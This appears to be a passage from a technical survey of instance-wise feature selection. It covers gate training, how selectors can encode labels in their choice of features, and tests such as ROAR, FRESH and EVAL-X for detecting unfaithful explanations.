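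Their remedy changes how the nodes store their scores. An ordinary node learns its scores $\log\alpha_i$ directly. In the new version, node $i$ learns a vector $\psi_i$, and a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that all nodes share turn it into scores:

$$\log\alpha_i=W\psi_i+b.$$

In the experiments, $\psi_i$ had as many entries as there were features. Setting $W$ to the identity matrix and $b$ to zero then gives back the ordinary method, so both versions can represent the same selections. They differ in the steps that training takes. For one node, without $b$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the scores to

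$$W\psi_i-\eta\big[WW^{\top}+(\psi_i^{\top}\psi_i^{\text{new}})\,I\big]\nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient with respect to the scores, $\psi_i^{\text{new}}$ is the updated vector and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term in the brackets lets the gradient for one feature also move the scores of others. The second changes the step size separately for each node.

The table gives mean test accuracy in percent over ten runs, with standard deviations, for three of the six datasets. Nilsson and colleagues also tried the diversity penalty, an alternative remedy that rewards differences between nodes' probabilities.

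| Method | Handwritten digits | Spoken letters | Mouse proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete autoencoder | 83.1 ± 1.2 | 75.8 ± 2.3 | 63.1 ± 6.5 |
| With diversity penalty | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 77.6 ± 0.8 | 68.4 ± 7.8 |
| With indirect scores | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 0.6 | 94.3 ± 1.5 |
| STG | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 85.0 ± 0.3 | 68.2 ± 1.1 |

The first and third rows use the same gates, loss and possible selections, so they show the effect of training alone more directly than most comparisons do. The new version also trained faster. On the digits, it exceeded the accuracy that the ordinary version reached after 200 passes through the data, and did so in about a quarter of the time. The diversity penalty targets duplicates directly but helped much less, so duplicates may not be the only problem.

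Part of the gain may come from the decoder rather than better features. According to Nilsson and colleagues, the ordinary method needs its decoder retrained after selection, but theirs does not. Training a fresh predictor on each final set of features would separate the two effects.

The results for STG are also a reason to avoid a general ranking of gates. STG beat the ordinary concrete autoencoder on all six datasets at predicting a label, but the concrete autoencoder had lower error on all six at reconstructing the other features.

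### When training and test masks differ

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, measured what is lost in pathology when switching from relaxed to hard masks. Their classifiers output one diagnosis for each microscope slide of tissue, which is cut into many small tiles. The classifier stayed frozen while a small selector learned to score the tiles. They then revealed the tiles from the highest score down and counted how many the classifier needed to give the correct diagnosis at least 90% probability.

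One version of the selector used concrete gates at a temperature of 0.5. The other kept exactly 32 tiles in each forward pass and used a straight-through gradient. The comparison used one classifier, the transformer TransMIL, on 1,043 slides of two types of lung cancer. Results are averages over three runs, or two for the selector without selection losses. The tile counts cover only the slides that reached 90%.

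| Source of the ranking | Tiles needed | Slides reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Scores derived from the frozen classifier | 7.33 | 91.7% |
| Selector without selection losses | 7.60 | 93.8% |
| Selector with concrete gates | 8.03 | 87.1% |
| Selector with exactly 32 tiles | 3.21 | 90.1% |

Training with concrete gates gave a slightly worse ranking than no selection training. Jung and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and testing. During training, every tile still reaches the classifier at reduced strength, so the selector can do well without picking out a few decisive tiles. The test then removes the unselected tiles completely. Unlike the hard version, the soft version also had a penalty that pushed its gates towards 0 or 1 and no fixed number of tiles, so the two versions differ in more than the softness of their gates.

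Other choices mattered at least as much. Removing any one of three terms from the hard version's loss cut the share of slides reaching 90% from 90.1% to between 20% and 34%. The hard selector's effect also depended on the classifier. It shortened the list of tiles on all three of the study's datasets with TransMIL, but with ASMIL, a classifier that is itself trained to select tiles, it raised the number of tiles needed on the lung slides from 1.36 to 4.16.

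A sufficient set was also easy to find on the lung slides. TransMIL separated the two cancers slightly better with 32 random tiles than with the selector's 32 (area under the ROC curve 0.969 against 0.954, where 1 is perfect). The advantage of hard gates is therefore in finding a very small set, and Jung and colleagues don't treat the choice of gate as their main result.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of hard concrete gates in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*. Their method removes attention heads and other internal parts of a language model while keeping its weights fixed. Hard concrete gates are sampled at random during training, but the finished model needs one fixed mask. Huang and colleagues argue that this mismatch harms the pruned model and that the noise from sampling slows training.

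Their alternative has no noise. Each gate is $\max(0,z)$ for a learned number $z$, so it can be exactly zero or larger than 1. A separate score between 0 and 1 estimates whether the gate is open, and the method makes this score sharper during training. The table shows average accuracy on a set of language tests with a fifth of the parts removed. Starting from hard concrete, each row adds one change to the row above.

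| Version | LLaMA-7B | DeepSeekMoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 65.96 | 62.28 |
| Hard concrete | 59.95 | 61.58 |
| No noise, plus a penalty on half-open gates | 61.74 | 61.65 |
| Gates may exceed 1 | 63.92 | 61.80 |
| Training also imitates the unpruned model | 64.13 | 61.84 |

On LLaMA-7B, removing the noise gained 1.8 points, but the same step also added a penalty, so removing the noise may account for only part of the gain. Allowing gates above 1 gained another 2.2 points. On DeepSeekMoE-16B, all the changes together gained only 0.26 points. Gates above 1 help in pruning because they let the remaining parts make up for the missing ones. They would make little sense on the inputs of a fixed medical model, where a gate of 1.2 would turn a body temperature of 39.2 °C into 47 °C.

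Differences between the two studies may explain why these results seem to contradict the linear regression experiment, where noise helped. Huang and colleagues start with every gate open in a network that already works, and they use straight-through gradients, so a closed gate can still receive a signal and reopen without noise. The studies also judge success differently. For a pruned model, it doesn't matter which of two interchangeable heads survives, but an explanation that switches between two genes from run to run is hard to use.

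Training and test masks can also differ because of how noise is added to the logits. *GFSNetwork* (Wydmański and Śmieja, 2025) describes a global selection method that adds a single Gumbel variable to each logit, while the standard relaxed gate adds the difference of two. At a logit of zero, the standard gate is more than half open in 50% of draws, and the GFSNetwork gate in 63%. The final rule keeps a feature only if its logit is above zero, so it discards some features whose gates were mostly open during training. The method still had the best median rank of 11 approaches on seven classification datasets with added random features. None of the others used random gates, so the result doesn't show whether this way of training gates is better than another.

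### Run times

Ellinson and colleagues timed four methods on artificial data with eleven features, using 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. The accuracy columns cover three datasets in which the features that matter vary from example to example. They give the range of the medians over 20 runs. REAL-X, the method of Jethani and colleagues, trains its predictor separately on random masks and its selector with REBAR.

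| Method | Run time | Important features found | Wrong features among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X (concrete relaxation) | 3 seconds | 44–53% | 47–65% |
| Hide&Seek (soft gates with noise) | 5 seconds | 97–99% | 3–4% |
| REAL-X (REBAR) | 76 seconds | 88–98% | 4–15% |
| INVASE (score function) | 79 minutes | 83–90% | 1–9% |

The times cover training, prediction and explanation for whole methods, so the estimator explains only part of the differences. INVASE has about 30 times as many parameters as Hide&Seek. L2X and REAL-X each have about 17 times as many, so size doesn't explain why REAL-X takes 25 times as long as L2X. REBAR alone doesn't explain the gap either, since one of its steps takes only about twice as much computation as a step with concrete gates. The separate training of the predictor and the number of training steps are more likely causes.

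L2X was the fastest method and the least accurate, but it has a handicap unrelated to its gradients. It always selects five features here, and in two of the datasets some examples have only three that matter. In the third dataset, every example has five important features, and 47% of L2X's selections were still wrong. INVASE was slow but found nearly all the important features except one. If it had always selected that one, it would have found at least 99.8% of them. Ellinson and colleagues attribute the omission to training the selector and predictor together, a problem that a better gradient estimator would not fix.

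### Choosing an estimator

The choice of training method depends first on whether the predictor gives gradients. If it doesn't, a score-function estimator is the natural choice, with a stronger baseline than a moving average, such as the losses of other masks drawn for the same input. If it does, the sentiment test supports using hard concrete rather than a basic score-function estimator, and relaxed gates take little enough compute to train many times.

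For a frozen model, the pathology results are a reason to try exact hard masks in the forward pass, because a frozen model can't adapt to unfamiliar masks. However, these results come from only one dataset and one classifier. When the predictor trains together with the gates, none of these studies isolates the estimator's effect on instance-wise selection, so the choice of estimator has to depend on tests with the user's own data.

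Such a test should hold the number of selected features equal, train each method from several random starts and report how often each feature is selected. Two random sets of six pixels out of 784 share 0.05 pixels on average, so even a modest overlap between runs is far above chance. If runs select different features, a new predictor should be trained on each selection. Equal accuracy suggests that the data contain interchangeable features, while differences in accuracy suggest that some runs got stuck in poor local optima. With 15 features or fewer, there are at most 32,768 masks, so an exact search on a fixed model can replace the comparison between estimators.

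## Can the choice of features give away the answer?

A predictor can be accurate on the selected features even if their values contain almost no information about the label. The selector receives the whole input, so it can predict the label and open different gates for different labels. The predictor then only has to learn which pattern of open gates goes with which label. This is called encoding. Some researchers call it leakage, although the closed gates still block the values of their features.

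Puli and colleagues describe a selector that is meant to show which facts in a patient's record separate bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. It selects the patient's height if the whole record makes pneumonia likely, and the patient's hair colour if it doesn't. Neither fact is related to pneumonia, but a predictor that receives a height can answer "pneumonia" whatever the height is, and be right as often as a predictor that receives the whole record.

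### Two bits and their sum

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. Perfect prediction should require both features, because if the first is 1, the label could still be 1 or 2. The selector in the table allows perfect prediction with fewer features.

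| Features | Open gate | Predictor receives | Label | Labels possible from that value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First | First feature = 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second | Second feature = 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1, 0 | Second | Second feature = 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 0 | None | Nothing | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 |

The selector opens the first gate only when both features are 1, and it then keeps the second gate closed. The predictor receives only the first feature, but it can infer that the second is also 1 and that the label is 2. The selector opens the second gate only when the features differ, so the predictor can infer that the first feature is the opposite of the second and that the label is 1. The selector closes both gates only when both features are 0, so an empty selection means that the label is 0.

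The selector passes one feature to the predictor in three of the four cases and none in the fourth, an average of 0.75 features. The predictor still gets every label right and could also reconstruct both features. If it used only the value it received and ignored how the selector chose it, its best prediction would have a 50% chance of being right in every row.

The usual training objective rewards this. With a penalty of 0.1 for each open gate, opening both gates adds a penalty of 0.2 per input, while the selector in the table adds an average of 0.075. Predictions are perfect in both cases. If only the label matters, the selector can reduce the penalty further by passing on the first feature when the two are equal and nothing when they differ, which takes an average of half a feature per input.

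The code works only if the predictor's input distinguishes a closed gate from a true 0. Oosterhuis and colleagues mark closed gates with a special symbol, and INVASE gives the predictor the mask as an extra input. For continuous measurements, a 0 is enough to mark a closed gate, because a real measurement is almost never exactly 0.

### Why exact zeros do not prevent it

As in the earlier example of the cough and heart-rate gates, an exact zero keeps a feature from affecting the prediction only while the mask stays the same. For the input (1, 1) in the table, changing the second feature to 0 changes the mask and lowers the prediction from 2 to 1, even though the closed second gate makes that feature seem irrelevant.

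*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) says the text method of Lei and colleagues provides "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds only once the mask is fixed, because an unselected word can affect which words the selector picks.

A mask with $d$ gates can take $2^d$ forms, so it can carry up to $d$ bits in addition to the selected values. Three gates are enough to distinguish eight diagnoses. A global mask is the same for every patient, so it carries no information about any individual patient. Puli and colleagues derive the same result from their definition of encoding, since a selection that never changes is statistically independent of everything else.

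### Ninety-six per cent from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to show how severe encoding can be. Each image has 784 pixels, and they let L2X select only one pixel per image. L2X's predictor identified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel.

The values of the selected pixels can't explain this accuracy. If pixels were only black or white, a predictor that always received the same pixel could give at most two answers, so it would be right for about a fifth of the images. But L2X could choose a different pixel for each image, and its predictor learned which positions went with which digit. Puli and colleagues point out that the selected pixel can even be a black one in the background.

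To find out how much the pixel values contribute, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random masks. These masks are unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X could not learn to predict the digit from the mask alone. The researchers then gave it the pixels that each method had selected.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
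| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

Answering "1" for every image would do about as well as the evaluator did with L2X's pixels. BASE-X is a comparison method that trains selector and predictor jointly with REBAR gradients. Its large drop shows that an unbiased, low-noise gradient estimator doesn't prevent encoding. For some images of a 1 or a 7, BASE-X selected few or no pixels, and an empty selection can also be part of a code.

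The result for INVASE is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues think its training worked poorly with so many pixels, because it selected nearly the same ones for every digit. A selection that hardly varies can't encode much about the answer, so part of the drop may have another cause.

### One feature is enough

Jethani and colleagues also proved that the one-pixel result follows from optimizing the training objective. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the features determine the label with certainty and that there are at least as many features as classes. Under these conditions, a jointly trained selector and predictor that reach the best possible value of the objective select at most one feature for any input.

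1. The selector receives the whole input, so it can compute the correct class.
2. It opens the first gate for the first class, the second gate for the second class, and so on.
3. The predictor learns this list and names the right class, whatever value comes through the gate.
4. The prediction loss is then as low as it can be. Any solution that opens more gates has a higher penalty and no lower loss.

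The code needs ten masks, one for each digit, and a 784-pixel image has 784 possible masks with exactly one open gate. The lemma holds for any penalty that grows with the number of open gates, so no choice of λ avoids the problem.

Few diagnoses follow with certainty from a patient's record. But if the label is the class that a trained model assigns, the input determines the label with certainty, because the model computes the class from it. Explaining a model in this way is therefore at least as exposed to encoding as explaining data.

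Uncertain labels offer only limited protection, because a mask can also encode a probability. The predictor learns a separate set of class probabilities for each mask, and the selector opens the mask whose probabilities best match the full input. With 11 features, there are 12 masks with at most one open gate, 67 with at most two and 232 with at most three. Three open gates are thus enough to transmit the probability of pneumonia to the nearest per cent. A further lemma by Jethani and colleagues states this in general. To encode a given number of probability vectors over $d$ features, the selector needs at most $J$ open gates, where $J$ is the smallest number for which

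$$\sum_{i=0}^{J}\binom{d}{i}\;\ge\;\text{number of probability vectors}.$$

For the patient with a temperature of 39.2 °C, with a penalty of 0.1 per open gate, the best honest mask was (1, 0, 1), which gave a total objective of 0.42. With three gates, there are four masks with at most one gate open, and these can encode four levels of risk. If one level matches this patient's risk given the full record, the prediction loss is 0.20, the same as with all three gates open. The penalty adds at most 0.1, so the total objective is at most 0.30.

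These lemmas describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Poor optimisation can therefore accidentally prevent the model from learning to encode the answer in its choice of features, and a better gradient estimator can make the explanation worse by helping the model learn to do so.

### Codes in text

Researchers working on text rationales call the same failure degeneration. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a toy example in which the selector passes on only the first word of a text for one class and only the last word for the other. The rationale is as short as possible and enough to predict the label, but it explains nothing. A selector could also encode the label by highlighting full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones. Passing on the selected words without their positions would disrupt the first code but not the second, because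 the predictor can recognise a comma anywhere. According to *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), a single comma or full stop per text is enough for high accuracy.

Something similar happens in trained models. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives the example of a negative review of a beer's appearance, which calls the beer cloudy, with lots of sediment, and compares it to swamp water. Lei and colleagues' method selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. A second version also gave the selector the label that a classifier had predicted from the full text, to help it find relevant words. Its selection was even less informative: a full stop followed by "looks", and "no" twice. A selector that has the predicted label can pass it on through its choice of words, whether or not those words are informative.

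Lei and colleagues' original beer-review system may have been less prone to this problem because it predicted numerical ratings. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that predicting ratings gives the selector more feedback than choosing between two classes, which makes codes less likely. This could help explain why 96% of the words the system selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance.

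A code can also start by coincidence. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes how a powerful predictor can pick up any trivial pattern that happens to differ between the rationales of the two classes. Training then favours selecting that pattern more often, which makes it more useful to the predictor. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) adds that maximising the mutual information between rationale and label, the principle behind L2X, doesn't prevent a shared code if the selector and predictor are powerful enough to develop one. Biases from their earlier training can also lead to such a code.

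Punctuation marks at least look suspicious to a reader, but Puli and colleagues give an example where the code looks like a sensible explanation. In their artificial film reviews, some sentences describe the reviewer's day as terrible and the film as "not great". The selector uses "not great" to work out that the review is negative, but selects "terrible" because, on its own, that word is the stronger sign of a negative review. A reader sees a negative word next to a negative label and has no reason to suspect that the word is about the day.

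### Features that decide which other features matter

A selection can also contain only relevant features and still leave out the most important one. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with three independent bits. If the third bit is 1, the label equals the first bit, and if the third bit is 0, the label equals the second. The third bit is called a switch feature, or control flow feature, because it determines which of the other two matters.

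In one example, an input has three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The third bit is a switch, and the label equals the first bit when the switch is 1 and the second bit when it is 0. A selector can read the switch and pass on only the bit that equals the label, so one feature per input is enough for perfect predictions. If the choice of bit carried no information, a first bit of 1 would mean a label of 1 with a probability of only 75%. The switch determines the choice but never appears in the explanation. For example, changing the input from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1) changes the label from 1 to 0 and the selection from the second bit to the first, but someone who sees only the selected bits can't tell that the switch caused this.

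Jethani and colleagues expect the same problem in medicine. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level means that images of the heart will be most informative about the risk of death. A normal level suggests that the pain has another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector that opens only the gate for the relevant image also reveals the troponin result to the predictor. The doctor sees that the image was marked as important but not that the choice of image depended on troponin.

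Their Lemma 2 covers labels that follow a decision tree in which some features act as switches that determine the branch, and each branch ends in a different set of features. It compares a selector that opens the gates for the switches and the features at the end of the branch with one that leaves out the switches. Both allow equally good predictions, because the mask identifies the branch even without the switches. The selector that leaves them out has a lower penalty, so the best solution never selects a feature that serves only as a switch.

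### The benchmark with a hidden switch

The developers of L2X and INVASE had both tested their methods on artificial data that contain a switch. Each example has eleven independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is 1 with probability $1/(1+f)$, where $f$ is one of three functions:

$$f_A=e^{x_1x_2},\qquad f_B=e^{x_3^2+x_4^2+x_5^2+x_6^2-4},\qquad f_C=e^{-10\sin(0.2x_7)+|x_8|+x_9+e^{-x_{10}}-2.4}.$$

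The sign of $x_{11}$ determines which of two functions applies. In the first dataset, the label depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_{11}$ is negative, and on $x_3$ to $x_6$ otherwise. A correct selection therefore includes $x_{11}$ for every example. The table shows how often each method selected $x_{11}$ in the experiments of Jethani and colleagues.

| Functions in the dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
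|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| A and C | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| B and C | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

Accuracy and the number of irrelevant features selected gave little sign of a problem, and anyone who relied on them would have preferred INVASE to REAL-X. At most 3.1% of the features that INVASE selected were irrelevant, and its predictions were slightly better than those of REAL-X, which selected $x_{11}$ every time.

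Lemma 2 implies that the best solution never selects $x_{11}$, so these rates are higher than the theory predicts. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimisation in INVASE. L2X selects a fixed number of features, so leaving out $x_{11}$ has no benefit if there is room for it. This fits the results for the third dataset, where L2X selected five features, each function uses four, and the rate was by far the highest. BASE-X, which has less noisy gradients, selected $x_{11}$ less often than INVASE in all three datasets, as expected if better optimisation leads to more encoding. However, the two methods also used different penalties in two of the datasets.

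### How often can a selector leave out the switch?

Ellinson and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a feature is a switch if the label depends only on which range the feature's value falls into. The feature may influence the label directly, and the label may be a number instead of a class. In one example, an ice-cream seller makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. A selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a missing temperature means warm weather. On cold days, the predictor receives the actual temperature. The predictions are perfect, but the explanation marks the temperature as unimportant on every day with sales.

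The same trick works for any one range of a switch feature. The missing value stands for that range, so the prediction loss stays the same and the penalty falls. The saving is greatest for the most common range. If $A_1,\dots,A_N$ are the ranges of feature $i$, a jointly trained pair can therefore leave the feature out at a rate of

$$\max_k\,P(x_i\in A_k)$$

and still reach a lower value of the objective than the honest solution. In the benchmark, $x_{11}$ is negative half the time, so a miss rate of 50% is achievable.

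In their own runs of the benchmark, Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE correctly marked $x_{11}$ as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. They consider the resulting miss rates, about 49% and 42%, close to the theoretical value of 50%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because 50% is not an upper limit, as they acknowledge, and on this benchmark Lemma 2 allows a selector to omit $x_{11}$ every time. When they gave the features a slight correlation of 0.1, INVASE identified $x_{11}$ in only 5.9% of cases, averaged over one run on each dataset. Choosing five features at random, as many as L2X selected, would include $x_{11}$ in 45% of cases, so L2X's misses may be due to poor selection as much as to encoding.

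### Two definitions

These examples share a mathematical property. Let $S$ be a set of features, $x_S$ their values for one input, and $E_S$ the event that the selector picks exactly this set. Puli and colleagues define a selection as encoding if, for a share of inputs greater than zero,

$$p(y\mid x_S,\,E_S)\;\neq\;p(y\mid x_S).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given only the values of the selected features. The left-hand side also takes into account that the selector chose those features. In the two-bit example, if the first feature is 1, labels 1 and 2 are equally likely. If we also know that the selector picked only this feature, the label must be 2.

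Puli and colleagues show that encoding occurs only if the selected values leave some doubt about whether the selector would pick this set of features, and knowing whether it would adds information about the label. If either condition fails, the choice of features adds nothing about the label that a reader couldn't learn from the selected values alone.

The definition doesn't mention a selector network, so it covers any method that chooses features separately for each input. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention network that learns a task with a switch almost perfectly. An explanation that consists of the feature with the highest attention weight leaves out the switch, as explanations from L2X and INVASE do.

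Oosterhuis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Label leakage occurs if the selection event changes the probability of the label, which for selectors without randomness amounts to the same thing as encoding. Feature leakage occurs if the event changes the probabilities of the unselected values. Writing $x_R$ for those values, a selector has no feature leakage if

$$p(x_R\mid x_S,\,E_S)=p(x_R\mid x_S).$$

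They prove that a selector is free of both kinds if and only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected values alone. Bayes' rule shows why this is so for feature leakage:

$$\frac{P(E_S\mid x_S,x_R)}{P(E_S\mid x_S)}=\frac{p(x_R\mid x_S,E_S)}{p(x_R\mid x_S)}.$$

The right-hand side equals one for all values exactly when there is no feature leakage, and the left-hand side equals one exactly when the unselected values do not affect the chance of the selection. Without feature leakage, a selector that never receives the true label has no label leakage either, because it could learn about the label only through the features.

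To find a violation, it is therefore enough to find two inputs that agree on the selected features but have different chances of getting that selection. In the example with two bits, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) agree on the first feature, but the selector picks that feature alone for (1, 1) and not for (1, 0).

Instance-wise selection can satisfy the condition. Suppose a selector always opens the temperature gate, never opens the cough gate, and opens the heart-rate gate only for patients with a fever. The mask varies between patients, but it depends only on the temperature, which the predictor receives anyway.

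The two definitions disagree about selections that depend on irrelevant information. In an example by Puli and colleagues, the selector picks the first feature if the fourth is positive and the second feature otherwise. The fourth feature is noise, unrelated to the label or the other features. The choice reveals its sign, which is feature leakage, but there is no encoding because the sign carries no information about the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that an unselected value should be fully excluded, and that feature leakage usually brings label leakage because features normally correlate with labels. Their condition is the right one for someone who needs to be sure that a closed gate hides a value. The weaker condition of Puli and colleagues is enough for judging whether the selected values account for a prediction.

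### Better than honestly possible

Oosterhuis and colleagues used their condition to measure leakage in existing methods. They took ten independent bits in five pairs and set the label to the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, linear programming could closely approximate the lowest prediction error that any selector without leakage can reach for a given average number of features. Every method received all the inputs and labels, so an error below this limit could only come from leakage.

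L2X and INVASE both went below the limit. So did TabNet, a network that chooses its features with sparsemax, which shows that exact zeros without random sampling don't prevent encoding either. TabNet predicted every label correctly with two features. Knowing the label for certain should require at least five, one from each pair, because a pair with neither feature selected might or might not add to the count. But the choice of features can itself encode the label, since there are 56 ways to select at most two features out of ten and only six possible labels.

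REAL-X also beat the limit, although its separately trained predictor never adapts to the selector's choices.

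## How can one test whether a selection is honest?

On real data, the best score an honest selector could reach is usually unknown, so researchers can rarely repeat the comparison that Oosterhuis and colleagues made. Most tests instead give the selected features to a model and measure how well it predicts the label. These tests differ in which model they use and in what that model could have learned about the selector.

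Puli and colleagues give an example small enough to check each test by hand. It is a noisy version of the earlier example with a switch. Three independent bits, a, b and c, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, the label equals b with probability 0.9. The full input therefore allows 90% accuracy.

In one example, an input includes the bits a, b and c, and the selector shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. A predictor trained jointly with this selector can repeat the bit it receives and be right 90% of the time. But the value of a alone predicts the label only 70% of the time, because a matches the label 90% of the time when c is 1 and 50% of the time when c is 0, and the two cases are equally likely. The remaining accuracy comes from c, which the selector uses but doesn't show. An honest selection would show c together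 with the selected bit.

### The original model on masked inputs

The test that needs the least computation runs the original model, which was trained on complete inputs, on only the selected features. "Learning to Explain", the paper that introduced L2X, proposed this measure and called it post-hoc accuracy. The original model was not trained with the selector, so it can't have learned to decode a prediction from the selector's choice of features. But its accuracy depends on what values replace the features that were not selected.

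Suppose zeros replace the hidden bits in the example. A selection that always shows only b gets 70% accuracy, and one that always shows only a gets 50%, although both bits are equally informative. The zero in place of c makes the model rely on b in both cases, but when only a is shown, b is also replaced by a zero that carries no information about its true value.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used ImageNet photographs to measure how unfamiliar inputs affect a network's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the accuracy of a network trained on complete photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from the missing information.

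Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a model can get better scores for its explanations without changing them. One such score, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the model's confidence when the selected words are removed. They gave a film-review classifier a detector that recognised whether an input was a complete review, only the selected words, or only the remaining words. Complete reviews went to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. For the other inputs, the modified model output whatever confidence gave the best score.

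Adding the detector raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. With it, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best explanation method scored without it. The manipulation was deliberate, but training also leaves an ordinary model's behaviour on masked inputs largely unconstrained.

### ROAR: removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues avoid unfamiliar inputs by training new models. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), evaluates methods that rank an image's pixels by importance.

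1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, between 10% and 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average the results of five such networks.

Removing the features that a better ranking puts first takes away more of the useful information, so accuracy should fall faster. On three image datasets, three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which each combine 15 noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

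Redundant features can make a good ranking look bad, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to the blurriness of the importance maps. Hooker and colleagues warn that if a model has built-in feature selection, the inputs it ignores must be masked before retraining. Otherwise the new network can use information the original never received.

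ROAR gives the dishonest selector in the three-bit example a perfect score. Removing the selected bit leaves c and the bit that c doesn't point to, which together carry no information about the label. The retrained model is therefore right half the time, which is the largest possible drop in accuracy.

If a selection encodes the digit in the positions of its pixels, the retrained network can learn the code from the pattern of removed pixels and remain accurate, so the selection scores badly. In keep-and-retrain, a variant that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, the new network can learn the same code, but its accuracy gives the selection a good score. L2X's one-pixel selections would probably pass that test easily.

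### FRESH: a new classifier for the selected words

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, also train a new model on what was selected. Their method, FRESH, builds a text classifier, but its last step can serve as a test. A support model first learns to classify complete texts. Its attention weights or gradients give every word a score, and an extractor keeps a fixed share of the words. A separate classifier then trains only on the kept words. Puli and colleagues describe FRESH differently, as predicting the label from the unselected inputs.

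The table shows F1 scores for the best version of each method.

| Task | Words kept | Full text | FRESH | Method of Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

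The final classifier can't influence the extractor, so they can't develop a code together. But the support model processes the whole text, so its choice of words may still carry information about the rest of the text, which the final classifier can learn to use. In the three-bit example, a classifier trained on the selected bits would reach 90% accuracy, the same as with the full input. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily explain why a particular rationale was selected.

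They also had people predict the label from the selected words. People have not trained on the selections, so a code made of commas and full stops would mean nothing to them. With continuous passages from film reviews, people were right 92% of the time for FRESH, 88% for the method of Lei and colleagues and 84% for random passages. On the reading task, the figures were 69%, 57% and 65%. FRESH's advantage over random passages was modest. People can also miss a hidden switch, since someone who repeats the bit shown in the three-bit example is right 90% of the time.

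### EVAL-X: an evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues exposed L2X's one-pixel code with EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random masks in which each gate opens with probability one half. If training succeeds perfectly, then for any set of features $S$, EVAL-X outputs $p(y\mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the selected values alone.

The evaluator then receives the features that the selector chose. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. A perfect prediction scores 0, and always answering 50% scores −0.69. In the three-bit example, the evaluator gives a probability of 0.7 to the bit it receives. For the dishonest selector, that bit is correct 90% of the time, so the score is

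$$0.9\log 0.7+0.1\log 0.3\approx-0.44.$$

| Selection | Evaluator's accuracy | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always a | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always c | 50% | −0.69 |
| c and the bit it points to | 90% | −0.33 |

The dishonest selection scores above both constant selections, which can't encode anything. Its accuracy is also no lower than the jointly trained predictor's, so comparing accuracies doesn't reveal the dishonesty. One clue is that the evaluator is only 70% confident but right 90% of the time, whereas an ideal evaluator's confidence matches its accuracy on random masks.

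Experiments show the same difference between kinds of encoding. L2X's one-pixel code for digits clearly failed the test. On chest X-rays, where about half the patients had an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator. On the first benchmark dataset with a hidden switch, L2X usually left the switch out, but the evaluator was still slightly more accurate than L2X's own predictor (68.4% against 67.1%).

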